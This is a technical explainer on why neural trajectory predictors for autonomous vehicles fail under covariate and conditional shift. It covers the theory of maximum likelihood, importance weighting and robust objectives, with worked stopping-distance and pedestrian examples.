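# Failure of trajectory predictors under covariate shift, and the limits of maximum-likelihood training

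## What trajectory predictors learn and how their inputs change

A trajectory predictor is a model that takes the recent motion of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, often together with a map, and outputs the paths they are likely to follow over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars and mobile robots need these forecasts to plan their own movements. For example, a car about to turn across a pedestrian crossing needs to estimate where the person on the kerb will be in three seconds. The simplest predictors assume that everyone keeps their present velocity. Current predictors are neural networks, and researchers fit most of them to recorded traffic by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded paths as probable as possible.

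Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* that modern maximum-likelihood forecasters perform well at short range within the training domain, but that "they often struggle to generalize under covariate shift". Covariate shift means, roughly, that the situations change while people's responses to any given situation stay the same. This literature uses the term more loosely than statisticians do. Whether the claim is true, and whether maximum likelihood is the cause, depends a good deal on what counts as covariate shift.

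### The task and the model

In the usual pedestrian set-up, which Liu and colleagues follow, the data give everyone's position every 0.4 seconds. For a woman walking across a university square, the predictor receives her last eight positions (3.2 seconds) and those of the people around her, and outputs her next twelve (4.8 seconds). If she covers half a metre every 0.4 seconds, she will walk six metres in the predicted period. A straight line is often a decent guess at her path, but it fails when she has to walk around a group coming the other way.

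Driving tasks require longer predictions and supply more context. *MotionLM* (2023) describes the main task of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic published by the robotaxi company Waymo. A predictor receives one second of motion, along with lanes and traffic-signal states, and outputs six trajectories for the next eight seconds, each with a likelihood. A car approaching a junction at 10 metres per second could end up 80 metres further on, in either side street, or still waiting at the line. One second of past motion is rarely enough to determine which. For this reason, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding a probability distribution over futures given the observed past. If $x$ is the entire input and $y$ is the future path, the target is $p(y \mid x)$.

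Most predictors have two parts. An encoder compresses the input into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns that list into future positions. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical example, a baseline built for the Waymo data. One network encodes each road user's last second of motion, others encode the lanes, the traffic signals and the interactions between road users, and a decoder outputs six paths from the combined result. Adding all of this context reduced the average error of the best path for vehicles from 2.63 to 1.34 metres, but it also made the forecast depend on many more things that may look different in another city.

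A common way to express several possible paths is a mixture,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, \mathcal{N}\big(y;\, \hat y^{k}(x),\, \Sigma_k(x)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\hat y^k$ is the $k$-th predicted path, $\pi_k$ is its probability, and $\Sigma_k$ describes how widely real paths scatter around it. At the junction, one component might go straight with probability 0.7 and another turn left with probability 0.2.

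### The training loss

Given $n$ recorded examples, maximum likelihood minimises the average negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The lower the probability the model gives to the recorded future, the more that example adds to the loss. Every example has the same weight, so each type of scene counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data.

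Squared error is a special case. Suppose the model outputs a single path $\hat y$ and treats real paths as scattering around it in a Gaussian with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and at each of $T$ time steps. Then

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t - \hat y_t\rVert^2 + T\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

The last term does not depend on the prediction, so minimising NLL here is the same as minimising squared error. The best single path under this loss is the average of the possible futures, which can be a poor forecast. If half the cars at a fork end up 10 metres to the left and half 10 metres to the right, predicting the middle, where no car goes, gives an average squared error of 100 square metres at the final step, compared with 200 for predicting either side.

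Predictors with several outputs avoid this, but many of them do so by leaving strict likelihood behind. Ettinger and colleagues train their six paths with a best-of-K loss, which scores only the predicted path closest to the truth:

$$\ell(x,y) = \min_{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t - \hat y^{k}_t\rVert^2.$$

For a mixture with equal weights and fixed variance, the best-of-K loss $\ell$ gives an upper bound on the NLL. The sum over components is at least as large as its largest term, so the true NLL is at most $\ell/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. But the loss contains no probabilities, so a model needs another term in its loss to learn which future is more likely. For example, predicting one straight path and one left path can bring the best-of-K loss to zero both at a junction where 99 of 100 cars go straight and at one where half do.

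An argument about maximum likelihood applies exactly to predictors trained on negative log-likelihood (NLL) or squared error, and only approximately to best-of-K models. Liu and colleagues criticise a broader class of objectives, those that average any task loss, such as squared error or NLL, over the merged training data.

### How researchers measure error

Two measures appear in nearly every study. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

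$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t-\hat y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert y_T-\hat y_T\rVert.$$

Suppose a pedestrian walks through (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), in metres, and the model predicts (1, 0.3), (2, 0.9) and (3, 1.8). The predictions are off by 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8 metres, so the ADE is 1.0 metre and the FDE is 1.8 metres.

For models with several outputs, minADE$_K$ and minFDE$_K$ are the ADE and FDE of the best of $K$ predicted paths. If the model in the example had also predicted a path with an ADE of 0.2 and an FDE of 0.6 metres, its minADE$_2$ would be 0.2 and its minFDE$_2$ 0.6, whatever probability it gave that path. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the $K$ paths comes close enough to the true one. In the Argoverse 2 driving dataset (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), the limit is 2 metres at the final step. Waymo uses separate limits for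 sideways and lengthways errors, and both are stricter for slow road users and near times.

The choice of $K$ greatly affects the measured error. BANet, which won the 2022 Argoverse 2 forecasting challenge, had a final error of 4.61 metres with one path and 1.36 metres with six. Ettinger and colleagues showed that minADE improves simply because a model is allowed more guesses. In tests in unfamiliar places, a predictor can therefore give most of the probability to a wrong path with little change in minADE$_6$, as long as one of its six paths is still sensible.

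### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Write $p_{\text{train}}$ for the training distribution, the mix of scenes the model learned from, and $p_{\text{deploy}}$ for the deployment distribution, the mix it meets in use. Covariate shift is the case in which

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{deploy}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x) = p_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid x).$$

Under conditional shift the second equality fails, so the same input goes with different futures. The planning benchmark *NuPlan* (2021) gives the example of Pittsburgh, where drivers have their own custom about who goes first when a car turns left at an intersection. A car waiting to turn left there therefore has a different likely future than it would at a similar intersection in Boston with the same oncoming traffic, and its recent motion and the lane map may not reveal the difference. A model that had learned Boston's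 $p(y\mid x)$ perfectly would still be wrong in Pittsburgh. Under pure covariate shift a perfect model would remain correct, and errors arise because real models learn $p(y\mid x)$ imperfectly where they have little data.

Which kind of shift occurs depends on what the input contains, and everyday descriptions of a change often leave that open.

**Denser crowds** are a covariate shift for a predictor that receives everyone's position, provided people still react to a given arrangement of neighbours as they did before. Only the frequency of crowded arrangements has changed. If the software drops distant people from the input to save memory, the input no longer captures their influence, and part of the change becomes a change in the distribution of future trajectories given the input.

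The effect of **unseen road shapes** similarly depends on whether the input includes a map. If it does, a roundabout gives a new $x$ when the training data had none. Without a map, a car entering the roundabout may have the same recent track as a car on a straight road, so the same $x$ leads to a different path.

**Replacing the tracker**, the software that links sensor readings into a path for each road user, is a less obvious case. Ettinger and colleagues produced the Waymo tracks after the drives, using heavy computation and each object's later positions. A tracker on board a moving car has neither advantage, and they measured clearly larger position errors for a baseline of that kind. A sidestep of 20 centimetres in the input probably means that the person has begun to swerve if the tracker is accurate, but may well be measurement error if it is noisy. A noisier tracker therefore changes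 the futures that go with a given input as well as the inputs themselves, which makes the shift partly conditional. Including a reliable noise estimate in the input could turn it back into covariate shift.

**Left-hand traffic** can fall on either side of the line. Let $c$ be the side on which people drive. Then

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

If the input reveals which side of the road traffic drives on, through lane directions on the map or other cars' movements, then $p(c\mid x)$ is 0 or 1 everywhere. Moving from Boston to Singapore then does not change this part of $p(y\mid x)$, so the shift is covariate. If the input does not reveal the side, $p(c\mid x)$ flips between the two cities and the shift is conditional.

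A predictor can make errors even without a change of city if its input lacks information it needs. Dulian and Murray (2020), in *Physically constrained short-term vehicle trajectory forecasting with naive semantic maps*, trained a predictor with squared error on recordings from both Boston and Singapore, using maps that marked drivable areas, road segments, lanes and walkways. They found that some predicted paths took the wrong side of the road, and they believe the model could not distinguish left-hand from right-hand traffic.

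Cities that differ in driving side usually differ in other ways too. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied driving policies, which steer cars instead of forecasting their motion. A policy trained to imitate Singapore drivers kept left in simulated Boston, and one of its cars met another head-on. Mirroring the Singapore map to suit a Boston policy raised that policy's success rate only marginally. Differences in road layout and in how local road users interact presumably account for much of the remaining gap.

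Liu and colleagues classify these changes differently. They call crowd density and sensor noise spurious features, inputs that correlate with the future in the training data but do not cause it. They class left- and right-hand traffic as a motion style, which varies from site to site. A change in the correlation between a spurious feature and the future is covariate shift only if the rest of the input already contains all the information the feature gave about the future. Otherwise, the feature was informative in training and is misleading elsewhere, which is conditional shift. A change in style is also conditional shift if the input does not show the style. Read strictly, their sentence about covariate shift therefore covers only some of the failures they set out to repair.

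### The main datasets and what their test sets measure

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. ETH-UCY consists of pedestrian tracks from five locations. nuScenes (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) has 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, labeled twice a second. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios from six US cities, and in each the predictor observes five seconds of motion and forecasts the next six. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds, also from six US cities, split into windows of about nine seconds.

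Benchmark organisers usually withhold the true future trajectories for the test scenes and score entries on a server. This stops competitors from tuning to the answers, but the test scenes can still resemble the training scenes. Wilson and colleagues split Argoverse 2 at random into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets, so the training and test scenes come from the same distribution. A larger test set would only measure in-distribution error more precisely. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) note in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* that the training and test scenes in such competitions share sensors, map format, post-processing, geography and scenario selection rules.

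*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using five predictors and about 45,000 Waymo scenarios. With a uniform split, displacement errors on the test part differed from those on the validation part by less than 1% on average. When the most crowded, the riskiest or the most structurally distinct scenes were held out instead, mean minFDE$_6$ was 11 to 21% higher on the held-out part.

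The makers of both Argoverse 2 and the Waymo dataset searched their logs for interesting interactions, such as merges, unprotected turns and near approaches, because most driving is uneventful. This selection is sensible for training, but it also makes each benchmark's mix of scenes differ from what a car meets on an ordinary day, even in the same six cities.

ETH-UCY is the partial exception, because researchers usually train on four of its locations and test on the fifth, which is new to the model. The weakness of this test is that crowd density, layout and walking habits may all change together from one location to the next. Liu and colleagues concede that each location's particular biases are hard to identify, so they added an artificial bias whose strength they could set.

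## Theory: what maximum likelihood guarantees when inputs change

A predictor may do badly in a new city because it was trained with the wrong loss, had too little data of the right kind, or had inputs that leave out what matters there. Statistical theory can separate these explanations, at least for idealised models. Maximum likelihood does better in theory than one would expect from the criticism by Liu and colleagues, but only under conditions that large trajectory predictors mostly fail to meet.

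### What the average log-likelihood measures

As the training set grows, the average NLL approaches its expected value over the training distribution. Adding and subtracting the log of the true probability $p(y\mid x)$ splits that value in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[-\log p(y\mid x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{train}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

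The first term measures how unpredictable people are, and no choice of $\theta$ affects it. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy,$$

which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives the identity for a single distribution. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Covariate Shift*, apply the same argument at each input separately, which is the form needed here. Minimising NLL therefore means minimising the KL divergence between true and predicted futures, averaged over training inputs.

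For two Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. Take one coordinate of a pedestrian's future position, with $\sigma = 0.5$ metres. A forecast whose mean is off by one metre lowers the expected log-likelihood by 2. If this error occurs in one scene in a thousand, it adds 0.002 to the average loss. Reducing the error in all the other scenes from 10 to 9.5 centimetres would lower the loss by about as much as removing the one-metre error.

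Deployment error has the same formula, with $p_{\text{deploy}}(x)$ in place of $p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Scenes that are rare in training but common in deployment therefore contribute little to the training loss and a lot to the deployment error, and scenes absent from training have no weight in the loss. A model may still do well on these scenes, because it uses the same parameters for all scenes and what it learns on common ones can carry over.

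### When the model family contains the truth

A model family is well specified if some parameter setting $\theta^*$ reproduces the true $p(y\mid x)$ at every input $x$. The KL divergence at $\theta^*$ is then zero for every $x$, so $\theta^*$ minimises the expected loss under any input distribution. Feng and Tian trace this observation to Hidetoshi Shimodaira. His *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that, with a well-specified model and a large sample, ordinary maximum likelihood outperforms any version that weights the examples by their inputs.

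Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to all methods. Their measure of error is the excess risk $R(\hat\theta)$, the amount by which the deployment NLL of the fitted model exceeds that of the true one. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$R(\hat\theta)\;\le\; c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)\log(d/\delta)}{n}.$$

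Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of parameters, $\delta$ a chosen probability of failure and $c$ a fixed constant. $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ are Fisher information matrices, with $S$ for the source (training) inputs and $T$ for the target (deployment) inputs:

$$\mathcal I_S=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{train}},\,y\sim p_{\theta^*}}\big[\nabla^2_\theta(-\log p_\theta(y\mid x))\big]_{\theta=\theta^*},$$

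and likewise for $\mathcal I_T$ with $x\sim p_{\text{deploy}}$. Each is a $d\times d$ table of second derivatives, which records how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from $\theta^*$ in each direction. Where the training loss rises steeply, the data fix that combination of parameters well. Where it is nearly flat, they hardly constrain it.

The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, comes from a large-sample calculation. The estimation error $\hat\theta-\theta^*$ is roughly Gaussian with covariance $\mathcal I_S^{-1}/n$, and a small error $v$ in the parameters raises the deployment loss by about $\tfrac12 v^{\mathsf T}\mathcal I_T v$. Averaging this increase over the distribution of the estimation error gives $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})/2n$. Without a shift, the trace is $d$. Deployment errors become large when predictions on the new inputs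 depend heavily on parameters about which the training inputs provided little information.

Ge and colleagues calculate this for linear regression, where training inputs are standard Gaussians in $d$ dimensions and deployment inputs have mean $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. The trace is $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2+\sigma^2 d$. With ten input dimensions, each shifted by three standard deviations with its variance unchanged, the trace rises from 10 to 100. The model can still reach the same accuracy, but it needs ten times as much data.

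They also proved a lower bound that applies to any method, even one given the exact deployment distribution of inputs. Near any given point, there is some true parameter setting for which the method's expected excess risk is at least about $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})/50n$. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a better worst case.

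The result assumes that the training examples are independent and that the shift is purely covariate. It also assumes that the loss has bounded third derivatives, that its sample gradients and second derivatives settle near their expected values at the usual rate, and that the training loss has one minimum. For the lower bound, the excess risk must also be convex, the Fisher information must change gradually as the parameters change, and both information matrices must be positive definite, so that moving the parameters in any direction changes the loss. Both bounds require $n$ to exceed a threshold. In the linear example, the threshold grows from about $d$ for a small shift to $d^3$ for a large one, and for a network with a million parameters $d^3$ is $10^{18}$. Ge and colleagues concede that some of their thresholds may be higher than necessary. Unlike most earlier results, theirs doesn't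 limit how much more common an input may be in deployment than in training.

### When the family is too simple

If no parameter setting reproduces $p(y\mid x)$ everywhere, the model is misspecified, and maximum likelihood converges to

$$\theta^*_{\text{train}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{train}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

the member of the family closest to the truth. Halbert White gave the rigorous conditions in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, published in Econometrica (1982). But "closest" now depends on the mix of inputs. With deployment inputs in the average the minimum generally lies elsewhere, and collecting more training data only brings the model nearer to the wrong point.

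The stopping distance of a car illustrates both cases. Suppose a car travelling at $s$ metres per second needs $s^2/10$ metres to stop, and someone fits a straight line by least squares to speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10. The best line is $s-1.67$, with a root-mean-square (RMS) error of about 0.75 metres. At 20 metres per second this line predicts 18 metres, while the car needs 40. Over speeds from 10 to 20 its RMS error is 11.6 metres, whereas the line $3s-21.7$ has an error of 0.75 metres. The family of straight lines therefore contains a reasonable model for fast cars, but least squares will not find it from data on slow cars, however much data there is.

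Now suppose the modeller uses the right form, a coefficient times $s^2$, and the measured distances scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of one metre. The Fisher information for the single parameter is the average of $s^4$, which is 2,000 over the training speeds and 62,000 over the deployment speeds. The trace is therefore 31, so excess risk is 31 times higher in deployment than in training. With 100 examples, the fitted curve is typically off by about 0.1 metres at the slow speeds and 0.56 metres at the fast ones. With 10,000 examples, these errors fall to 0.01 and 0.056 metres. The extrapolation succeeds even though the two speed ranges do not overlap, because the modeller knew the formula and had to estimate only one coefficient from the slow-speed data.

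A misspecified model's best fit does not always depend on the mix of inputs. The single-path predictor that predicts the middle of a fork is misspecified, because one Gaussian cannot describe two turnings. But if the network can output the correct average at every input, that average is the best its family can do at each $x$ separately, so changing the mix of scenes does not change it. Covariate shift causes trouble when improving the fit in one kind of scene worsens it in another. The straight line has to make this trade-off, but a very flexible network may not have to.

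Flexible models can have this problem too. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied kernel ridge regression, whose model classes range from straight lines to very rich families of curves. If the true function lies outside the class, the fit again converges to the best approximation for the training inputs. They note that the true function can lie outside even an infinite-dimensional class, such as when the class contains only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. Traffic has such jumps. For example, a driver a metre further from an amber light may stop instead of driving through.

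### Weighting the training examples

The classical correction is importance weighting. It multiplies each example's loss by how much more common its input is in deployment than in training:

$$L_w(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

The factor $p_{\text{train}}$ cancels in the expectation, so $L_w$ is an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss under covariate shift. Shimodaira showed that this ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model as the sample grows.

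Weighting works in a version of the stopping example where 1% of training cars drive at 10 to 20 metres per second, the rest drive below 10, and all deployment cars are fast. Plain least squares still has an RMS error of 10.3 metres on the fast cars. Weighted least squares, with weights of 100 for fast cars and zero for slow ones, finds the good line and has an error of 0.75 metres.

In the original version, training includes no fast cars, so every training example has weight zero and weighting achieves nothing. The method needs overlap, meaning that any input that can occur in deployment must also be possible in training. Where overlap fails, the density ratio is infinite, which Feng and Tian describe as "not fixable in general".

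Overlap alone may not be enough, because large weights make the estimate noisy. With weights of 100 on 1% of the data, $n$ examples give an effective sample size of only $n/100$. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri) gives simple cases in which the method fails, and proves learning guarantees for unbounded weights if the average squared weight is finite. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that accurately estimating an average by weighting takes roughly $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{deploy}}\,\|\,p_{\text{train}}))$ samples, a number that grows very quickly with the number of inputs. A pedestrian's eight past positions are 16 numbers. If each were an independent Gaussian and its mean moved by one standard deviation, the divergence would be 8 and the required sample size about 3,000. With ten such pedestrians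 in the scene, the divergence would be 80 and the required sample size would have 35 digits. Real tracks are far from independent, so these figures are too high, but a whole traffic scene with its map is a very large input.

Weighting is harmful when the model is well specified. Ge and colleagues derived a bound for the weighted estimator that is never smaller than the bound for plain maximum likelihood and that requires the weights to be limited. They also show that weighting is minimax optimal for certain misspecified problems that they constructed for the purpose.

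For moderate samples, which lie between the two cases, Shimodaira proposed an intermediate weighting, chosen by estimating the expected loss. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) combines fits with several strengths of correction instead of picking one, and proves that for misspecified linear models the combination does as well, in the limit, as the best possible mixture of those fits. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes weights from a summary of the input, which reduces their variance provided the summary keeps the information that the outcome depends on.

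Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, avoid the ratio altogether. They fit the sum of two functions, $f+b$, to the training data, penalise the size of $b$ on unlabelled deployment inputs, and then discard $b$. The auxiliary function can absorb patterns peculiar to the training inputs, which leaves $f$ free to suit the deployment ones. With squared error and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the method in effect minimises

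$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{deploy}}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}\,\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2\right],$$

where $f^*$ is the true average outcome. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so no example can dominate. In a test with 4,096 inputs and a deliberately small network, exact importance weights deteriorated quickly as the shift grew, although the experimenters supplied the true densities, and TILT stayed the most stable. But the fraction is zero wherever $p_{\text{train}}$ is zero. The method gains its stability partly by ignoring errors on inputs that training never contained, and in the stopping example without fast cars it would rate every curve equally good. Yamamoto and Wainwright tested it on synthetic regression and artificially degraded photographs, so its value for traffic is unknown.

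These methods need inputs from deployment but not their outcomes, which is useful in medicine, where a diagnosis may take years. There is less reason to use them for trajectories, because a car that records a scene in a new city for a few more seconds also records the outcome, and its developers could train on that directly.

### Why weights lose their effect in large networks

Weighting the training examples changes the fit only if the model cannot fit them all exactly. The straight line cannot, so the weights determine where its errors fall. A network with more parameters than it needs can reduce the training error to zero on every example, and the weights then have little effect on the fit.

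Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared, and networks with different weights agreed on individual photographs about as often as networks with different random starting points. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, each restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later offered a theoretical explanation for why the effect fades.

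These were classification experiments, but Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for squared error (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training). For a linear model, every gradient step is a weighted sum of the training inputs:

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\,\big(\hat y_i^{(t)}-y_i\big),$$

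where $\eta$ is the step size and $q_i^{(t)}$ the weight of example $i$ at step $t$. Whatever the weights, the parameters can move only within the space that the inputs $x_i$ span. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the data. Weighted and unweighted training therefore end at the same model. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide networks, and found that regularisation helps only when it is strong enough to worsen the training fit noticeably.

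How far this applies to trajectory predictors depends on whether they fit their training futures exactly. People in nearly identical scenes go different ways, and a predictor that stops training before it memorises each path still has some training error. Weighting can then change how that error is spread across the training examples, by an amount that depends on when training stops. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) mentions importance tempering as an alternative designed for over-parameterised networks.

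### Are large networks approximately well specified?

Ge and colleagues argue that their favourable case is the relevant one, because modern models are so expressive that they nearly contain the truth. There is something to this. A large network is a much better approximation to human motion than a straight line is to a parabola, and Gogolashvili and colleagues likewise suggest that extra capacity brings a misspecified problem closer to a well-specified one. But nearly containing the truth is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the fitted network has an average KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the truth over training inputs. The same average over deployment inputs is

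$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[w(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(x)\big]\le W\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(x)$ is the divergence at input $x$ and $W$ is the largest value of the density ratio $w$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and some deployment scenes are 1,000 times rarer in training, the bound is 10, which is useless. The limit on the density ratio that the theorem had made unnecessary comes back as soon as "well specified" becomes "approximately well specified".

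Extra capacity can also break the other assumptions, beginning with the one about the Fisher information. Let $a$ be a pedestrian's own speed and $b$ the speed of the people around her, both measured from their averages, and suppose that how far she walks in the next second depends only on $a$. A model $\theta_1 a+\theta_2 b$ is well specified, with true parameters $(1, 0)$. In the training data people mostly walk in groups, so $b$ differs from $a$ by only about 0.02 metres per second. In deployment they walk among strangers and the difference is 0.4. If the difference is unrelated to $a$, the trace is $1+(0.4/0.02)^2=401$, compared with 2 without a shift. The training data determine the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$ precisely but only weakly constrain how it is divided between the two parameters. If the two speeds were always equal in training, $\mathcal I_S$ would have no inverse and no amount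 of data would determine the division. Here $b$ is a spurious feature in the sense of Liu and colleagues. Maximum likelihood eventually learns to ignore it, but needs about 200 times as much data as the in-distribution error would suggest.

Trajectory inputs are highly redundant, because successive positions, headings, lane directions and neighbours' movements largely determine one another in ordinary traffic. In *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024), a follow-up to the paper by Ge and colleagues with several of the same authors, Tang, Wu and colleagues analysed linear models with more parameters than examples. They divide the inputs into a few major directions, in which training data vary a lot, and many minor ones, in which they vary little. If deployment inputs also vary little overall in the minor directions, ridge regression (least squares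 with a penalty on large coefficients) can keep its usual error rate of $1/n$. If they vary a lot there, Tang and colleagues construct a case in which the error falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the size of the penalty. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 100 times as much data instead of 10 times as much.

They show that principal component regression, which discards the minor directions before fitting, regains the $1/n$ rate if the true signal lies mainly in the major directions. The walking example does not meet this condition. The method would keep the average of the two speeds and discard their difference, so it would permanently give the neighbours half the weight. In deployment, this adds about 0.2 metres of error for each second ahead. Dropping directions that hardly vary in training is safe only if they do not matter, and the training data cannot confirm that.

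Scenes missing from the training data create a similar difficulty. Suppose the stopping-distance model has one coefficient for speeds up to 10 metres per second and a separate one above that, so the family still contains the truth. If all deployment cars are fast and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training cars are, the trace is $1/\varepsilon$. With one fast training car in a thousand, the trace is 1,000, compared with about 30 for the single-coefficient model. With no fast training cars, the data do not constrain the second coefficient at all. A more flexible model is more likely to contain the truth, but it is less able to extrapolate because fewer of its parameters apply to both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

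The assumption of a single minimum fails for nearly all neural networks, though often harmlessly. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. Ge and colleagues still obtain a bound in a comparable case, phase retrieval, where $\theta$ and $-\theta$ fit equally well. The failure is harmful when parameters with the same training loss give different forecasts on other inputs, as with the undetermined coefficient for fast cars. The parameters that training finds then depend on the architecture, the starting point and the optimiser. Ensembles use this by treating disagreement between separately trained networks as a sign of an unfamiliar scene.

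Under conditional shift the theorem does not apply. Even a predictor that has learned $p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$ perfectly has an excess deployment loss of

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{deploy}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{deploy}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{train}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

If a car turning left goes first 10% of the time in the training city and 60% in the new one, a model that learned the 10% rate loses an average of about 0.75 nats of log-likelihood at each such turn, compared with a model that uses the 60% rate. Reweighting the training examples by their inputs cannot remove this loss, since the inputs may have the same distribution in both cities.

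The maximum-likelihood loss therefore does not account for covariate shift. It has no term for the deployment inputs and gives rare scenes little weight. Forecasts for scenes absent from the training data depend on the model's design, and if the model family is too simple, training converges to the wrong fit. Even so, another objective would not generally do better with the same data. When the family is correct and the training inputs determine all its parameters, no other method does much better than maximum likelihood. Otherwise, any improvement has to come from more information or from an assumption about how deployment will differ.

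### Objectives for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) makes such an assumption explicit. Instead of the average loss over the training distribution $P$, it minimises the worst average over a set of nearby distributions:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\ll P,\;D(Q\|P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between distributions, $\rho$ limits how far $Q$ can be from $P$, and $Q\ll P$ means that $Q$ gives no probability to anything impossible under $P$. In practice $P$ is the training set, so $Q$ can only reweight recorded examples. The method therefore protects against changes in the proportions of familiar scenes, but no $Q$ can include a roundabout that is absent from the data.

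A common variant, Group DRO, divides the data into known groups and minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. As Zhai and colleagues describe it, the algorithm repeatedly multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current loss, then trains on the weighted data. It can be used without knowing the deployment mix, but someone has to define the groups. For stopping distance with slow and fast groups, the line that minimises the worst group's loss is $2s-6.7$. The table compares it with the earlier fits.

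| How the line is fitted | RMS error at 0–10 m/s | RMS error at 10–20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, slow cars only | 0.75 m | 11.6 m |
| Least squares, 1% fast cars | 0.83 m | 10.3 m |
| Weighted for an all-fast deployment | 11.6 m | 0.75 m |
| Smallest worst-group error | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |

The robust line has four times the error on slow cars but avoids disastrous errors on fast ones. That trade-off could be sensible for a safety-critical system. A modeller with the right curve would not have to make it, since the same curve is best for both groups.

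The worst-case loss has another weakness in traffic. By the split of NLL given at the start, a group's loss is its unpredictability plus the model's divergence from the truth. Pedestrians milling about outside a station may have the highest loss only because nobody could predict their paths. A robust objective would then give them more weight, and give less to a group where the model is wrong and could improve. Subtracting an estimate of each group's unavoidable loss would help, but such estimates are hard to obtain.

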